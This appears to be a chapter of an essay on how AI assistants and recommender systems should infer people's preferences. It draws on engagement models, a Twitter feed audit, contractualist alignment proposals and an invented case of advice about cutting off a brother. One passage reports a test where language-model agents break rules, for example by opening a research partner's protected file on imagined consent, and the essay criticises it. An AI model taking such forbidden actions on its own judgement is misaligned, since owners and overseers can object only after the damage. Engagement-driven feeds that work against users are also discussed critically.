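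After watching Joe take cake at n lunches, an assistant should assign a probability of logistic(β × n) to his preferring cake, where β is how rational it assumes he is. With β = 3, it is 95% sure after one lunch and stops asking. With β = 1, it stops after three lunches, and with β = 0.5, after five. An assistant that overestimates how rational Joe is will act too soon.

But if the cake was at the front every time, a low β only delays the mistake. The same display produced all of Joe's choices, so five lunches provide little more evidence than one, but the formula treats each lunch as independent, with its own chance of a slip. After enough lunches, the assistant will be almost certain of what Joe prefers at any β above zero, and it may be wrong.

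The most important assumption is therefore that people's errors are independent of each other and of the options available. More data will then correct a badly chosen β, and even a crude model will usually reach the right answer. But if the assumption is false, more data makes the system more confident without making it more accurate. An assistant that saw Joe at several different counters would be better able to infer his preferences than one with a thousand records from the same cafeteria, though it would still have to assume that he doesn't care where on the counter his lunch was.

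## How an AI system should reason with people

An assistant that had watched Joe choose food at many counters might find that he wants fruit when he plans his week and cake when he is hungry. More records of his choices wouldn't show which wish the assistant should act on. Any system that recommends videos, ranks news or gives advice faces this choice, because people often do one thing and later wish they had done another.

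### More watching, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. When a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away. Kleinberg and his colleagues imagine a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can measure only how long they stay, to show that this mistake doesn't depend on greed.

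In their model, a user watching one video after another has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a video hooks the impulsive self, which starts the next one before the reflective self can object. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. Every video also takes time in which the user could have gained W by doing something else.

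On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p), which are worth nothing to her. So

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the benefit would be negative. Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, so she wants five videos.

| p, the pull on the impulsive self | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
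|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adopted every change that lengthened her sessions would push p up to 0.83. She would then watch twice as many videos as she wanted and be no better off than if she had never opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, engagement is always highest at the point where the benefit reaches zero. If the platform raises p slightly further, she quits, and the platform could not have predicted this from its records of her sessions.

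Videos that appeal to impulse aren't always bad for her, since she may also enjoy them more. If v = 2 + p, she does best when p is about 0.55. She then watches about six videos and gains 6.5, more than she would from videos with no pull. But engagement still peaks where her benefit is zero, which is now between 14 and 15 videos.

A platform that relies on engagement can misjudge what a user values even if she never watches on impulse. Suppose she wants to mend a tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to her. One short video worth 5 gives her a net benefit of 4. A series that takes her five episodes on average, each worth 1.5, gives her a net benefit of only 2.5, but she watches five times as much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide only under fairly strict conditions, such as when no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is worth about the same.

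The platform could ask people how satisfied they were, and it would learn more by comparing their answers before and after a change to the feed than by comparing long sessions with short ones. When p is 0.75 in the table, her longer sessions leave her more satisfied than her shorter ones, because a long session often means that she wanted a lot of videos that day. A platform might take this as proof that its feed is healthy, although her benefit is less than half of what it would be with no pull.

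### What Twitter's ranking chose

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's feed with 806 American users, whom they recruited over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking, which predicted what that person would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. People had chosen those accounts themselves, so the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom they follow. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

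| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets it held people's attention with things they said they would rather not see. But people slightly preferred its choices for tweets overall, so the audit doesn't support the popular idea that the whole feed worked against its users. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general.

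Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people wanted on reflection. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen, they kept the ten that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it improved mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

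People's considered answers had a bias of their own. A feed that followed those answers might leave someone calmer but less aware of what her opponents think. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, though, and people might welcome polite tweets from the other side if there were more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But users hadn't asked for that rule, which came from the researchers' view of what is good for public debate.

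### Knowing better than the user

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and it has the same weakness as purified preferences, since it isn't obvious why Joe's preferences at the mirror should override his preferences at lunch. A designer who forgets this may make the opposite mistake to Twitter's. A nurse who watches an hour of silly videos after a night shift may say in a survey that she ought to read more. If the app offered her documentaries because of that answer, it would be serving her ideal of herself instead of her need for rest.

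Measures of regret have a similar flaw. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a platform could eliminate regretted use completely by driving everybody away.

A reminder to take a break is a gentler way to help, and their model shows when it works. Suppose that one item in ten is a reminder, which has no value or pull and does nothing to satisfy the user's wish for videos. If p was 0.8 beforehand, her benefit rises from 1 to about 1.9. If p was 0.5, her benefit falls from 4 to about 3.6, because the reminders mostly interrupt videos she wanted to watch. A platform that imposed reminders on everyone would therefore help some people and annoy others. Some platforms let users add reminders themselves, which seems much better. A user knows better than the platform whether she tends to lose track of time, and she can switch the reminders off if she is wrong.

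This suggests a limit on how far a system should side with a person's reflective self. It can reasonably hold her to a wish she has expressed about this kind of situation, as long as she can withdraw it. It has much less reason to act on a wish it has only inferred.

### Ruth and her brother

Unlike a feed, a chatbot that gives advice has the advantage of being able to ask people what they mean. But the questions people bring to it can matter much more than which video to watch next. Suppose Ruth has lent her brother money for years and never been repaid. After he insults her at their mother's birthday party, she asks an AI assistant at midnight whether she should cut off contact with him.

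An assistant that tried only to give the answer she would rate most highly would probably tell her to do it. If she asked again the following week, after a friendly phone call, it might tell her the opposite. Both answers would match her preferences at the time, but neither would help her much.

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even for a system with one user, because they change and depend on context and on other people. They think the system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under such norms, the assistant might first find out whether Ruth was safe. It might point out that it had heard only one side, describe options short of a complete break, and leave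 the decision to her. Because its role is different, an assistant at a charity for victims of domestic violence might have a norm against ever urging a caller to reconcile.

This approach deals well with the change between midnight and the following week, since the norms stay the same while Ruth's mood changes. But nobody has much experience of what makes a good general-purpose assistant, whereas doctors and lawyers have had centuries to work out their norms. People might also agree on a bad norm. In a town where everyone thinks family comes first, negotiation could produce an assistant that tells Ruth to forgive her brother whatever he has done.

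Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent people's values in more detail. They argue that a ranking of options mixes lasting values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and omits the reasons for the ranking. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to her parents. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate values from these other influences and record how one value supports another. The "full stack" includes companies and markets as well as AI systems, because a platform can reduce a user's wish for connection to a count of daily users.

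With such a model, the assistant would ask Ruth what she hoped to protect by cutting contact with her brother. She might say that she wants to stop feeling like a fool. The assistant could then suggest that she refuse to lend him any more money, which would protect her self-respect and perhaps let her keep the relationship. If the assistant learned that her husband had been pressing her to drop her family, it would treat her wish to do so with more caution.

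But someone has to decide that the husband's influence is pressure and not good advice. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of economists who try to clean up preferences, saying that they have to bring in judgements about human flourishing from outside. Their own approach also brings in such judgements, but has the advantage of stating them openly, where people can argue about them. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

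Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, are more hostile to the economic way of thinking. Of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values, 79% never said what values are, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. Only 3% described values in the context of people's actual lives. They found these papers by looking for work that cited four well-known papers on training models on human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most used the methods of that field. Some of the ratings were also unreliable. Two readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was rich or thin.

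Smart and colleagues conclude that the field should stop relying on utility maximisation and learn from anthropologists, who study values as part of a particular way of life. They don't design a system, but their argument suggests that one helping Ruth might find out what breaking with a brother means where she lives. In one family it might mean fewer awkward dinners. In another, he may be the one who looks after their mother, and Ruth could lose her place in the community if she broke with him.

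That is worth knowing, but a system that reasoned this way might treat Ruth as a typical member of her culture. Culture predicted individual offers poorly in the ultimatum games, and someone who is thinking of leaving her family may well disagree with her neighbours about families. A utility function can also give weight to other people and to many different goods, so Smart and colleagues overstate their case when they say that utility maximisation commits its users to seeing values as individual and reducible to a single thing. But a utility function doesn't record why those people and goods matter, which is closer to Edelman and colleagues' complaint.

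### An agreement nobody has to negotiate

All three proposals have to say what happens when people's values conflict, and Ruth's decision also affects her brother and their mother. Contractualists hold that the right thing to do is whatever everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, adopt this ideal but note that working out such an agreement is often too slow and expensive. They therefore want AI systems to approximate it with cheaper methods, just as resource-rational people use heuristics. (Tan and Franklin are among the authors of this paper, of *Full-Stack Alignment* and of the earlier critique of preferences, so the resemblance between the three is weak evidence that researchers are converging.)

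Levine and colleagues score an agreement by measuring each person's gain compared with having no agreement, then multiplying the gains together. In this invented example, no agreement means no contact.

| Arrangement | Ruth | Brother | Mother | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly dinners, as before | −2 | 6 | 7 | 11 | none, because Ruth loses |
| Family occasions only, and no loans | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 24 |
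| Messages about their mother's care only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

An assistant that maximised total well-being would advise Ruth to return to the weekly dinners. A contractualist assistant would reject them, because she could be better off with no contact, and would suggest meeting only on family occasions. If her brother were violent, every arrangement might leave her worse off than no contact, and the assistant should support a complete break. The result depends heavily on what counts as having no agreement. If the table had used the present quarrel as its baseline, her brother could have bargained with his ability to go on making her miserable.

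The most accurate method is for the people affected to negotiate. In Ruth's case, the assistant could help her write to her brother. The next most accurate is to simulate the negotiation by working out what each person would say. The method that takes the least effort is to apply a rule that has produced acceptable results in similar cases. A system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the effort it takes. Suppose that a rule would lead on average to an arrangement worth 15 and a simulation to one worth 22, with penalties of 1 and 5. The simulation is then better, at 17 compared with 14. If the arrangements were worth only 1.5 and 2.2, the rule would be better. The system should therefore use rules in ordinary cases where little is at stake and simulate the negotiation in unusual or serious ones.

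The formula has a technical problem because it subtracts a penalty for thinking from the product of people's gains. Multiplying the gains means nobody has to compare Ruth's happiness with her brother's. If someone recorded her gains on a scale ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and the same arrangement would win. But the penalty for thinking would stay the same, so a simulation could start to seem worthwhile for a trivial matter. Subtracting the penalty therefore requires the common scale that multiplication had avoided. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

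They also tested the idea on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, following a familiar rule gave the right answer. In the other half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule, for instance by opening a protected file belonging to a research partner nobody could reach. Different prompts told the models to apply rules, simulate a bargain, or first decide which method suited the case. A minimal prompt asked only for a decision.

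Models that applied rules wrote little and did very well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated bargaining were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models that chose their own method wrote an intermediate amount and were usually accurate. Models given the minimal prompt also did reasonably well. The prompt to choose a method seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

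This shows that models can follow such instructions and save effort by doing so. It's weaker evidence that they reached good decisions, because the researchers set the correct answers by asking what an ideal bargain would produce. A model told to look for that bargain was bound to do well. Nobody asked the owners of any protected files whether they would have agreed. An agent that breaks rules whenever it can imagine the owner's consent could do a lot of damage if it is wrong, and the owner could not object until afterwards.

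### Rules or trained judgement

AI companies also have to decide how much of this to leave to the model. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, mostly favours judgement over rules. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but warns that they can't anticipate every situation. For example, it worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does no good, would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, such as helping someone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

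OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives more prominence to rules and to an order of authority than the constitution does. It places OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users may change. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Model Spec also relies on the model's judgement and the constitution also sets out whose instructions carry more weight.

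Applying a rule takes some judgement. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". Most people would let through a doctor hurrying to a patient in an ordinary car but stop an ambulance driver on his way to see friends, because they understand what the sign is for. Edelman and colleagues doubt that a written list of principles gives a model this understanding, and describe automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming a slur. The explanations in Anthropic's constitution are partly meant to provide this understanding.

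Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition can help settle how much judgement to allow a model. We have good reason to trust a model's trained judgement on whether a program works, because programs behave regularly and a test gives quick, clear feedback. But Ruth may not know for ten years whether she was right to break with her brother, and no training signal will ever include the answer. If raters compared possible replies to someone like her, the model would have learned which reply sounded wise to them.

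Judgement about families is probably less reliable than its fluency suggests, but a strict rule would be no better, because nobody has the feedback needed to write a good one. The model should therefore do less. It can help Ruth see her options and what she might regret, without pushing her towards one she can't easily reverse. Strict rules make most sense where a single mistake would be a disaster and people are likely to try to talk the model into making one.

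### Advice that looks thoughtful

Ruth might trust the assistant more if it visibly took its time. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies of this tendency, 11 of them with people. Participants read short descriptions of someone who solved problems either by quick intuition or by long reflection, with high, low or unstated accuracy. They then rated how good a reasoner the person was and, in most studies, how smart the person was and how far they would follow the person's advice.

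Participants consistently preferred a person who reflected to one who relied on intuition, even when both had scored 95% on earlier problems or both had scored 5%. The preference held among people in France and India, and among people who had only about six seconds to answer while remembering a pattern, so it is itself largely an intuition. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, which are now old models, gave ratings much like people's, probably because they had learned the same attitude from human writing.

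In one study, people could win £1 by betting on which of four reasoners would solve a problem. The accurate deliberator received 76.8% of the bets, and the equally accurate intuitive reasoner 21.6%. The descriptions gave both reasoners' accuracy only as "very high", so people could still have guessed that the deliberator was slightly better. Preferring deliberation can also be sensible when accuracy is equal, because someone who works through a problem in steps can usually show them to others, who may find a mistake. The result may not apply to all advice, since the descriptions concerned difficult reasoning tasks, and De Neys and Raoelison expect people to want a quick answer to a question such as "Do you love me?"

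They warn that human and AI advisers could exploit this preference by making their advice look deliberate, regardless of its quality. A language model can do this easily, since it can produce three pages of reasons for cutting off a brother as readily as three pages against. The length of its advice is therefore no evidence of quality, just as the length of a persuasive model's list of facts isn't. The reasoning may also have come after the verdict, as Haidt thinks it usually does in people.

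Ruth would do better to check whether the advice depends on the facts. She could describe the same quarrel in a new conversation, as her brother would tell it, and ask whether he should cut off contact with his sister. If the assistant sides with whoever is telling the story, its reasons didn't produce its answer, however carefully it set them out. She could also change one fact that ought to matter, such as whether he had apologised, and see whether the advice changes.
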